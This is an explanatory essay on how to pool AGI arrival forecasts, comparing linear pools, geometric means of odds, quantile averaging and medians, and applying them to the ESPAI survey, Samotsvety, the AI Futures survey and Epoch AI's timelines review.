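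The density pool also gives confident sources more influence. When the standard deviations differ, each source counts toward the center in proportion to its weight divided by its variance. If the long source's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, it would count four times as much, and the pool's median would rise from 9.2 to 14.8 years. The linear pool's median would rise only from 9.0 to 10.6. The extra influence is helpful if a source's confidence reflects knowledge, and harmful if the source is overconfident.

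Taking the geometric mean of the odds at each year can give an interval a higher probability than any of the sources gives it. Here, it gives a 27.9% chance that AGI arrives between years 5 and 10, while the three sources give 23.2%, 26.9% and 13.2%. Pooling the odds of that event directly gives 20.4%.

Averaging log odds can also lose external Bayesianity, so the result depends on whether the sources are pooled before or after updating. If three years pass without AGI, pooling first gives a 15.8% chance of AGI by the end of year 5, while updating each source first gives 14.4%. The results differ because the sources assign different likelihoods to those three years given "AGI within five years", even though they assign the same likelihood given any particular arrival date. This happens because they spread their probability differently over the dates within the five years. The density pool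 gives 16.2% in either order.

The density pool is the better choice for anyone who wants external Bayesianity for a whole timeline. But the yearly version needs much less information. It works on a few cumulative probabilities, which is often all a survey collects, so nobody has to guess the shape of each source's density.

### Changing the periods changes the answer

The density pool fails the marginalization property. Its answer for the next five years depends on how finely someone divides up the rest of the timeline. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that a geometric pool has a definite value only once someone has specified the list of outcomes. In the three-source example, the probability of AGI within five years changes like this:

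| Periods in the pool | Pooled probability within 5 years |
|---|---|
| 0–5, after 5 | 25.7% |
| 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, after 20 | 28.1% |
| 0–2, 2–5, 5–10, 10–20, after 20 | 27.2% |
| Infinitely many short periods (the density pool) | 27.3% |

The pooled answer changes from row to row even though the sources' forecasts stay the same, because splitting a period lowers its share of the pool whenever the sources disagree about how the probability divides within it. The short source puts most of its remaining probability just after year 5, and the long source puts most of its remaining probability after year 20, so few of the later periods get a high probability from every source. Splitting the later years therefore raises the pooled probability of the first five. The linear pool gives 32.2% in every row.

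Alex Mennen's post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simpler example. Exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling the total to 100% raises each to a third, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

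These differences are small, even though the sources disagree a lot. A bigger problem is that whoever picks the time periods has some control over the result. Anyone who publishes a density pool should at least state the periods used.

### One source's zero

If any source with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool gives it zero too, because the pool multiplies the sources' probabilities together. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, quote an older survey's remark that zeros "constitute vetos". If every outcome is vetoed by at least one source, the pool is undefined. For example, one source might be certain that AGI will arrive before 2040 and another certain that it won't.

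Baccelli and Stewart defend the veto for cases where everyone starts from the same probabilities and then learns only true facts. A zero then means that someone has evidence ruling the outcome out, so the pool is right to drop it. Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this with two coin flips. One person sees that the first flip is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Multiplying their probabilities correctly leaves only heads-then-tails, while the linear pool leaves two-thirds of the probability on sequences that one of them knows to be false.

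A zero in an AGI forecast rarely has that kind of backing. It may be a rounded answer, which is a practical concern for surveys such as ESPAI, or it may come from the choice of curve. The three invented sources give "never" zero probability because lognormal curves always reach 100% eventually. If a fourth source gave "never" a 20% chance, the density pool would still give it zero.

A very small probability from one source can pull the geometric mean of odds close to zero. If the long source put the chance of AGI within two years at one in a million instead of 0.6%, the geometric mean of odds would drop from 5.4% to 0.3%. At one in a billion, it would be 0.03%. The linear pool would stay near 11% in both cases. With three equally weighted sources, cutting any one source's odds a thousandfold cuts the pooled odds tenfold.

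### Should it be the default?

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to pool forecasts, partly because it had outperformed simple averages in a large study of geopolitical forecasts. Sevilla also cited the way it handles extreme forecasts and its external Bayesianity, a property that makes a group act like one consistent Bayesian.

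Sevilla gives the example of an outsider who assigns an event a 10% probability and an insider with privileged information who assigns it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The linear pool is about 5% in both cases, so the insider's extra evidence has almost no effect. The geometric mean of odds is 1.04% when the insider says 1 in 1,000 and 0.33% when the insider says 1 in 10,000. Sevilla acknowledged that the choice of rule usually matters little when all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, because the two pools then typically differ by less than three percentage points.

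Mennen objected that the example assumes the insider knows more. If so, the insider should get more weight under any rule, and the example doesn't support averaging log odds with equal weights. An extreme forecast also isn't always a sign of good evidence. Before 20 coin flips, someone with no special information gives each possible sequence a chance of about one in a million. Someone who gives one particular sequence a 10% chance is claiming to know something. The geometric mean of their odds gives that sequence a 0.03% chance, which is much closer to the uninformed forecast than to 10%.

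Mennen's more fundamental objection to external Bayesianity is that new evidence should change each source's weight, because some sources will have expected it more than others. In the example with a Bayes factor of 3, the weights change from a third each to 43%, 35% and 22%, and a logarithmic pool of the updated forecasts with those weights gives 82.5%. Pooling before or after updating gives the same result, 77.6%, only if the weights stay fixed, as though the evidence had revealed nothing about which sources were more reliable. With a linear pool, the two orders give the same result only if the weights change.

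Sevilla replied that pooling forecasts doesn't by itself provide new evidence about the forecasters, so their weights are a separate matter. That is a fair answer for forecasts made on one day, but it is less convincing for a pool updated every year, because some people's forecasts have matched AI progress since 2023 much better than others'. Keeping equal weights throughout ignores that record under any pooling rule, but it looks like an advantage only under the logarithmic one.

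Sevilla later listed exceptions to the recommendation. Sevilla would average the probabilities when the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and would either remove badly calibrated outliers or use a rule that is less sensitive to them, such as the median.

### How Samotsvety pooled its forecasts

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) guarded against outliers in its September 2022 AI forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, then taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. This gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe.

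Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts preserves external Bayesianity for a yes-or-no question, because evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor doesn't change which forecasts are dropped. It also prevents a single forecast of zero from forcing the combined probability to zero, although two such forecasts still would.

The group published the range of its 11 forecasts, so we can calculate how much the trimming mattered. For AGI within 20 years, the forecasts ranged from 10% to 70%, and putting those two extremes back leaves the pool at 32%. For transformative AI by 2100, they ranged from 45% to 99.5%, and putting the extremes back raises the pool from 81% to 84% because one forecaster gave 99.5%.

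In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) published forecasts from eight members for a system that could pass a demanding Turing test. Averaging their log odds gave probabilities of 30% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 82% by 2100, while averaging their probabilities directly gave 31%, 63% and 81%. The choice of method made little difference because the forecasts were close together, with all the 2030 probabilities between 20% and 40%.

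Fitting curves to the forecasts mattered more. Atkinson, who was updating Epoch AI's review of timelines, fitted a gamma distribution to each member's answers and then took the geometric mean of odds at each year, which gave 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. The 2100 figure was seven points higher than the same rule gave without the gamma curves. Part of the gap probably arises because a gamma curve always rises towards 100%, whereas two of the eight forecasters had put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80% to 90%.

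## Should one combine median dates or whole distributions?

The three invented sources have median waits of 4, 8 and 24 years. The mean of those medians is 12 years, their geometric mean is 9.2 and their median is 8, while the linear pool reaches 50% after 9.0 years. These four methods give different estimates, and the longest is 50% longer than the shortest.

The answers differ partly because the rules average in different directions. On a chart with years along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the linear pool works vertically: it fixes a year and averages the probabilities. One can also work horizontally, by fixing a probability and averaging the years. Quantile averaging does this at every probability level p:

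T(p) = w₁T₁(p) + w₂T₂(p) + … + wₙTₙ(p)

Here Tᵢ(p) is the time at which source i's cumulative probability reaches p. Setting p to 50% gives the average of the median dates.

In each invented source, the 10% quantile is the median divided by 3.6, and the 90% quantile is the median times 3.6. The quantile average has a median of 12 years, so its 80% interval runs from 12/3.6 to 12 × 3.6, or 3.3 to 43 years. The table also shows the results of using the geometric mean or the median instead of the ordinary mean at every quantile level.

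| | Mean of years | Geometric mean of years | Median of years | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
| Median | 12 years | 9.2 years | 8 years | 9.0 years |
| 90% quantile | 43 years | 33 years | 29 years | 47 years |
| Within 2 years | 3.7% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| Within 5 years | 19.1% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| Within 20 years | 69.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 73.1% |

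The linear pool has the widest interval, and its chance of AGI within two years is three times the quantile average's.

The geometric mean of years gives the same curve as the density pool here, but only because the sources are equally confident. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that when curves differ only in position and spread, quantile averaging keeps their shape and averages their positions and spreads. In log years, a more confident source therefore has no extra influence on the median. Halving the long source's standard deviation, which raised the density pool's median to 14.8 years, would leave the geometric mean of the medians at 9.2.

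### Why the median works in both directions

With an odd number of sources, taking the median year at each probability gives the same curve as taking the median probability at each year. With three sources, the median probability of arrival by year t is at least p exactly when two or more sources give at least p by then. A source gives at least p by year t exactly when its p-quantile is t or earlier. So the median probability is at least p exactly when two or more of the p-quantiles are t or earlier, which is the same as their median being t or earlier. The same proof works for a larger odd number, with "a majority" in place of "two or more".

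Hora and colleagues (2013) showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that taking the median in either direction gives the same result under certain conditions. Taylor and Meng (2023) proved in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that, with an odd number of sources, taking the median along a slanted line also gives the same result. Adamczewski chose the median for a reanalysis of ESPAI only because it has this property, and asked readers for a proof.

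With an even number of sources, the analyst has to average the middle two, and must again choose between averaging years and averaging probabilities. If a fourth source has a median of 40 years, the middle two are the sources with medians of 8 and 24 years. Averaging their years gives a median of 16 years and a 12% chance of AGI within five years. Averaging their probabilities gives a median of 13.9 years and a 19% chance. Working with years and working with probabilities are sure to give the same result if the middle two curves coincide, or if the analyst, instead of averaging, always takes the earlier of the two middle years and the higher of the two middle probabilities. In a panel of hundreds, the middle two are usually so close that the choice doesn't matter.

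The median curve may not match any single forecast. If the middle source were much less certain, with a standard deviation of 3, the median curve would follow the short source at two years, the middle source at five years and the long source at 50 years.

Outliers have little effect on the median, which is both its main advantage and its main drawback. If the short source's median fell from 4 years to 1, the linear pool's five-year probability would rise from 32% to 44%, while the median across sources would stay at 32%. Using the median is therefore better if the short source is unreliable, but worse if it is the only source that has seen the newest systems.

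### Very late dates and "never"

A few enormous answers can dominate an average of years. ESPAI's 2023 round asked some respondents how many years it would be until there was a 90% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Adamczewski concluded that averaging years would put the date for almost any probability of arrival essentially infinitely far away.

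Averaging the logarithms of the years reduces the problem, but the choice of scale is arbitrary. The three medians of 4, 8 and 24 years average to 12 directly, 9.2 using logarithms and 7.2 using reciprocals. The linear pool doesn't depend on the scale, because relabeling the dates leaves every probability unchanged. The median doesn't depend on it either when the number of sources is odd.

"Never" answers cause a worse problem, because even one can make the average date infinite. If a source gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving, its cumulative curve levels off at 80%, so its 90% quantile is infinite. Averaging that quantile with finite dates gives infinity, however little weight the source has.

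A quantile average therefore gives "never" the highest chance that any source gives it. If three sources give "never" a 0% chance and a fourth gives it 20%, the quantile average is 20%. The linear pool with equal weights gives 5%, while the density pool and the median both give zero.

If one panelist in a thousand gives AGI less than a 50% chance of ever arriving, that panelist's median date is infinite, and so is the mean of the panel's median dates. An analyst could drop the answer, but that would exclude a panelist for being skeptical. The median of the panel's dates stays finite without dropping anyone, as long as more than half of the panelists have a finite median date.

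### Why quantile averages are narrower

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool but a lower variance. For the three invented sources, both means are 19.8 years, but the standard deviation is 26 years for the quantile average and 35 for the linear pool.

Sampling from each combined distribution shows why. A draw from the linear pool comes from one randomly chosen source. To draw from the quantile average, one picks a random percentile, finds each source's date at that percentile, and averages those dates. This always averages a date that is early for one source with dates that are early for the others, without choosing between sources.

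Disagreement between the sources' medians therefore doesn't widen the quantile average. Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that shifting one source's whole distribution earlier or later leaves the quantile average's variance unchanged. Similarly, the top of the quantile average's 80% interval is 13 times the bottom, as it is for each invented source. If the medians were 1, 8 and 96 years, that ratio would still be 13, while the linear pool's would be about 280.

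Whether this is a good thing depends on why the sources differ. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends quantile averaging when the differences resemble sampling error. Suppose several analysts fit the same model of AI progress to slightly different data, and each reports an appropriate amount of uncertainty. Their central dates will differ by chance, and a mixture would count those differences as extra uncertainty. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses quantile averaging for a similar reason. Its component forecasts are already well calibrated, so a mixture of them would be too wide.

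If the sources hold rival theories, quantile averaging can produce a forecast that contradicts all of them. Suppose one forecaster thinks current methods will lead to AGI in about 4 years, and another thinks AGI needs a breakthrough and will take about 24. Both are fairly confident, with standard deviations of 0.3 in log years. The first gives a 0.1% chance that AGI arrives between years 10 and 18, and the second gives 17%. The linear pool puts the chance at 8%, but the quantile average puts it at 67%.

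Howerton and colleagues tested both situations with simulated epidemics. Their models differed on whether immunity wanes, which strongly affects the total number of cases. For that total, the linear pool scored better than the quantile average on 84% of the simulated outcomes. Waning hardly affected the peak number of cases, and the models' forecasts of the peak differed mainly because of their assumed transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of those assumed rates, the quantile average scored better on 71% of the outcomes.

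Results from real forecasts are mixed. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler found that quantile averages did better for US economic growth and inflation. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averages also beat linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases.

Cooke found the opposite in 49 expert studies, which included 580 questions with known answers. A statistical test rejected the calibration of the quantile average in 28 of the studies, but rejected that of the equally weighted mixture in only 2. Part of the explanation is that only 26% of the experts passed the same test individually. A mixture has extra spread that helps make up for overconfident experts, which quantile averaging lacks.

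A project that combined COVID-19 projections months ahead found a similar result. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, report that a linear pool without the highest and lowest values outperformed a median of the models' quantiles. The pool's intervals were wider than the median's but still too narrow. Its 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical single model.

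Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a slanted line and using past data to choose its angle. Past data can't settle the angle for AGI, but its forecasters seem to disagree mainly about how AI progress works, so averaging probabilities looks like the better choice. The sources may also form clusters, and Howerton and colleagues suggest that one rule may then suit combining forecasts within a cluster and another combining across clusters. For example, one could average the quantiles from several runs of one timelines model, then average the resulting probabilities with those from forecasts based on other theories.

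### The information lost with only median dates

Quantile averaging at least uses the whole of each distribution. Averaging only the median dates discards the rest, and panels with the same median can still disagree widely about how likely AGI is to arrive much earlier or later.

Suppose two panels of three forecasters have the same medians for AGI's arrival: 10, 12 and 15 years from now. In the confident panel, each forecaster's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.4 in log years, so the forecaster with the 12-year median gives a 68% probability to arrival in 8 to 18 years. In the unsure panel, the standard deviation is 1.5, and the corresponding range is 2.7 to 54 years.

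| | Confident panel | Unsure panel |
|---|---|---|
| Median dates | 10, 12 and 15 years | 10, 12 and 15 years |
| Median of the medians | 12 years | 12 years |
| Average chance of AGI within 5 years | 2% | 28% |

Every method of combining the medians gives the same result for these panels, yet a government might reasonably do little about a 2% chance and a great deal about a 28% chance.

The median of medians can also hide disagreement between forecasters. It is 8 years for a panel whose individual medians are 8, 8 and 8 years, and also for one whose medians are 1, 8 and 96 years. If each forecast is lognormal with the usual log standard deviation of 1, the average chance of AGI within two years is 8% for the first panel and 28% for the second.

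Averaging medians has a poor record too. In the expert studies discussed in *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), the average of the experts' medians had a mean error of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of an equally weighted mixture of their distributions. A few huge errors account for most of that gap. The geometric means of the errors, which are less affected by extremes, were 0.63 and 0.43 respectively. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) advises against combining experts' point estimates at all and recommends combining their distributions.

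### The AI Futures survey

Published headline dates for AGI often combine medians anyway. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs an annual forecasting survey with AI Digest. Lifland (2026) explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the survey's aggregate forecast is the median of the forecasters' medians. In the 2025 round, the median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

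That figure is the group's median, so a few extreme answers can't move it much. But the group isn't a cross-section of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less.

Epoch AI also reports that half of the participants expected this milestone by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. The 90% is a share of participants, not the probability that the milestone arrives by 2040. A participant whose median is 2039 counts toward that share but still gives nearly even odds to a date after 2040.

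For a rough calculation, suppose the participants' medians follow a lognormal distribution that matches those two figures, counting from the start of 2025. If each participant's own forecast has a standard deviation of 1 in log years, the linear pool gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2040 and doesn't reach 90% until about 2052. The chance by 2040 rises to 87% if that standard deviation is 0.5 and falls to 74% if it is 1.5. The headline year is 2030 in all three cases, so a planner can't use it to work out the chance of arrival after 2040.

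The survey's revenue question shows how combining medians can lose information. The aggregate forecast, a median of medians, was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The result was $30.4 billion. Of the 111 valid 80% intervals that participants also gave, 58% contained the true figure, so many people had allowed for revenue that high, but the aggregate did not show this.

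The aggregate did better on AI benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Lifland observes that getting the benchmarks about right would naively suggest that AI is on track for 2030.

A year of accurate benchmark forecasts gives a planner little reason to prefer short timelines to long ones, because participants with median arrival dates of 2030 or earlier forecast the benchmarks about as well as those with later medians. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what high scores mean for the arrival of human-level AI.

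Organizers could fix much of this by asking for more than a median. Adamczewski recommends against reporting only the year with a 50% chance, and suggests publishing at least two points, such as the years with a 20% and an 80% chance. For planners worried about early arrival, the most useful addition would be each participant's probabilities for a few fixed years, including the next two or three, and for "never". Anyone could then average those probabilities without guessing the shape of the curves.

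## How much does the pooling rule change the AI researcher survey?

ESPAI asks each respondent for three points on their probability curve, and AI Impacts publishes the individual answers, so anyone can pool them again under a different rule. In the October 2023 round, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues responded. In December 2024, Adamczewski reprocessed their answers and got a headline median of 2073 instead of the published 2047.

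### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of its timing questions. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching the milestone within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person saw the same version throughout.

The survey also described human-level AI in two ways (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The HLMI question had 1,714 respondents and the FAOL question had 774.

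The raw answers look like this:

| | Tasks: median | Tasks: mean | Occupations: median | Occupations: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 41 | 40 | 508,000 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 1,310 | 70 | 784,000 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 457,000 | 100 | 1,010,000 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 18% | 0% | 6% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 35% | 2% | 12% |
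| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 55% | 10% | 25% |

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, then combined the fitted curves in an equally weighted linear pool.

The fitted curves give every respondent a probability for every year, so the two versions can be combined. They also make survey rounds easier to compare, since "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each round.

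### The wording matters as much as the rule

The two halves of the sample gave very different forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that the pooled median for the task question was 17 years among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years among people who gave probabilities for fixed years. Those medians correspond to 2040 and 2057, and the published forecast of 2047 pools both groups.

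Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the gap comes from the wording, not from who answered. It appears throughout the survey. For automating the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent given fixed years put a 50% chance on 2043. About 85% of respondents given fixed probabilities named an earlier year for a 50% chance.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years, and it also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. This is odd, because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, or be close to doing so.

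Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. But both the question about full automation and the task question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before people reached the occupation question, they forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first could easily make full automation seem further away.

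In a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers at a constant pace gave a median of 19 years. That is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and well below the 93 years from the one about occupations.

### What the reanalysis changed

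Adamczewski made three changes that affect the numbers. He merged the task and occupation questions, took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible ones.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of curves (published method) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of curves (published method) | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
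| Both questions, mean of curves (rough calculation) | about 2036 | about 2071 | well after 2110 |
| Both questions, median of curves (reanalysis) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The reanalysis gives the occupation median as 2110 in a summary table and 2116 in the text. The journal article confirms 2116, and elsewhere describes the same forecast as 93 years from 2023. The 2110 may come from rerunning the method with new code, or it may be a mistake. The discrepancy hardly affects the forecast, because the curve is so flat there that six years changes the probability by at most three percentage points.

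The third row of the table helps separate the effect of merging the questions from the effect of changing the rule. If both questions get equal weight, the mean of all the curves lies halfway between the two published curves. In 2110, for example, the mean is about 65%, compared with 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations. The other dates in that row come from treating each published curve as lognormal between its known points.

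Merging the questions therefore accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. Switching to the median then barely changes the 50% year, but it moves the 20% year about 12 years later and the 80% year much earlier. That leaves 55 years between the 20% and 80% years, compared with 79 for tasks alone and 792 for occupations alone. Combining two sets of answers that disagree this much would normally produce a wider range than either set alone.

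Replacing the gamma distributions made almost no difference, even though some of them fitted badly. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can usually match only two of a respondent's three points. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared error in probability, which penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally near 99% and near 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, so the odds were off by a factor of 777.

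Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a logarithmic penalty, other standard distributions, and his own proprietary curves, which pass through all three points. None of these changed the pooled forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Gamma curves had a larger effect in Atkinson's pool of the Samotsvety forecasts.

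### Should the two questions be merged?

Adamczewski argues that the two questions are different wordings of the same one, and that publishing separate results lets readers pick the one they prefer. He checked 20 works that cited the survey's preprint. Seven reported a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the task result and one gave both. So most readers who have heard of the survey have probably heard the task result of 2047 and not the occupation result of 2116.

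He acknowledges the objection that people may not have stable opinions to pool if their answers depend this much on the wording. He replies that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, so anyone who objects to merging should also object to the published results.

That is a good reply, but a merged forecast also depends on how much weight each question gets. The reanalysis gives the two questions equal weight by resampling the occupation answers, since fewer people answered that question. If each respondent counted once, the tasks question would get 69% of the weight, and the same rough calculation would put the mean curve's median at about 2060 instead of 2071. Neither weighting is clearly right. The 2073 figure is mostly a midpoint between the answers to two questions, so it doesn't show what year a typical researcher would give.

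### Why the median starts lower and ends higher

For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. The early gap also appears in the raw answers, where the median chance of full automation of labor within 20 years is 2% and the mean is 12%.

The mean and median differ because the answers are heavily skewed, and the direction of the skew changes over time. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give full automation of labor a very low probability, but a minority give it a high one, which raises the mean and has little effect on the median. By 2080 and 2100 there are two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and by 2500 most respondents are nearly certain that full automation will have happened, while the remaining skeptics hold the mean down. The task question has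 the same pattern, but with less skew and no strong split into two camps.

A split like this makes the median curve steep. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents are certain that a milestone will arrive by some year, and the other 60 are certain that it won't. The mean is 40% and the median is 0%. If 20 of the 60 expect it a decade later, the mean rises to 60% over that decade and the median jumps to 100%. The median curve makes arrival in that decade look certain, although only a fifth of the respondents expect it then.

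The narrow range from 2048 to 2103 is therefore not a sign of agreement. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Adamczewski shades this range on his graph, and he is more confident about adding the shading than about any of his other changes. The original graphs showed a few dozen individual curves and a 95% confidence interval for the mean. That interval is narrow because the sample is large, and a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

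He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and calls the mean a reasonable option. His results of 2048, 2073 and 2103 are therefore an alternative to the published figures rather than a correction.

For someone preparing for early arrival, the mean looks like the better choice here too. The median chance of full automation of labor within ten years is 0%, which doesn't reflect the respondents who thought it was possible. The mean is less informative about late dates. For occupations, it reaches 80% in 2843, a date that depends heavily on people who gave enormous waiting times, some of whom may have meant "never".

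### Answers of 0% and 100%

The survey also shows why the geometric mean of odds can be impractical for a large group. A single answer of 0% rules out an outcome in the pooled forecast, and ESPAI has many such answers. At least half of the people asked for the chance of full automation of labor within ten years gave 0% or a number that rounds to it. More than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople gave a 100% chance of automation by 2073, which rules out the job not being automated by then.

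Samotsvety's method of dropping the highest and lowest forecasts wouldn't help, because hundreds of extreme answers would remain.

Fitting curves makes the problem worse because, at nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer treats them as exactly 0% or 100%. Rounding also favors high probabilities, because standard computer arithmetic can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. So an extremely confident "yes" becomes a certainty, while an equally confident "no" does not. Better software could fix the rounding, but not the answers of exactly 0% and 100%.

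One way around this is to cap the extreme answers, which statisticians call winsorizing. With a cap at 10% and 90%, for instance, every answer below 10% becomes 10% and every answer above 90% becomes 90%. The geometric mean of odds then works, but its result depends heavily on the cap. Suppose 60% of respondents say 0% and the other 40% say 50%:

| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
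|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

The ordinary mean of these answers is 20%, close to the result with the 10% cap. In the real data, Adamczewski found that the mean of probabilities was similar to a geometric mean of odds with answers capped at about 10% and 90%, for both tasks and occupations, so averaging probabilities treats an answer of 0.1% much like one of 10%.

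He considers that an extreme level of capping, and says it would be odd to distrust probabilities of 10% and 90% when the survey itself asked for the years that match them. But he doesn't recommend a milder cap for the headline forecast, because the choice is subjective and has a massive effect. The right cap can't be determined from the answers, since a respondent who writes 0% might mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and the table shows how much that difference would matter.

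Averaging years doesn't work for this survey because of its enormous waiting times, and Adamczewski found that even the geometric mean of years had numerical and conceptual problems like those of the geometric mean of odds. That left him two workable rules, the mean of the probabilities and the median.

### The 2024 survey and older results

The 2023 results are no longer the latest. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on a fourth round, carried out in 2024, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

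AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, explains that the questions have stayed almost identical across rounds so that results are comparable. In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, paid participants, and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to respond. About 15% took the survey. The *FAQ* lists first among the survey's limitations that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", partly because they change with the wording of the questions.

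Survey rounds also need to use the same pooling rule to be comparable. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds, and the code can produce either a mean or a median, with the questions merged or separate. Reprocessing the same 2023 answers moved the headline median from 2047 to 2073. That 26-year change is twice the 13-year shift in the task forecast between 2022 and 2023, which was big news at the time.

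The earlier shift was a real change of opinion, since AI Impacts used the same method in both years:

| Survey round | Tasks: 50% chance | Occupations: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The task forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also shared 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. Forecasts for 21 of these moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Researchers' views on full human-level AI seem to have changed far more than their views on the individual steps.

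The 2023 figures are best read as what AI researchers thought that October. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027. Updating the forecast requires newer answers, and even the 2024 round is two years old.

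## Should models and personal judgments be pooled by the same rule?

ESPAI collected only personal opinions, but some collections of AGI forecasts also include explicit models, which calculate arrival dates from stated assumptions. The research institute Epoch AI used a different rule for each kind when it reviewed the AI timelines available in 2022 and early 2023. It averaged the probabilities from five models and took the geometric mean of the odds from five judgments. The pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments.

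Both dates are now badly outdated, but the review is still a good test case because Epoch AI published its inputs, weights and reasons.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
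| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Published pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

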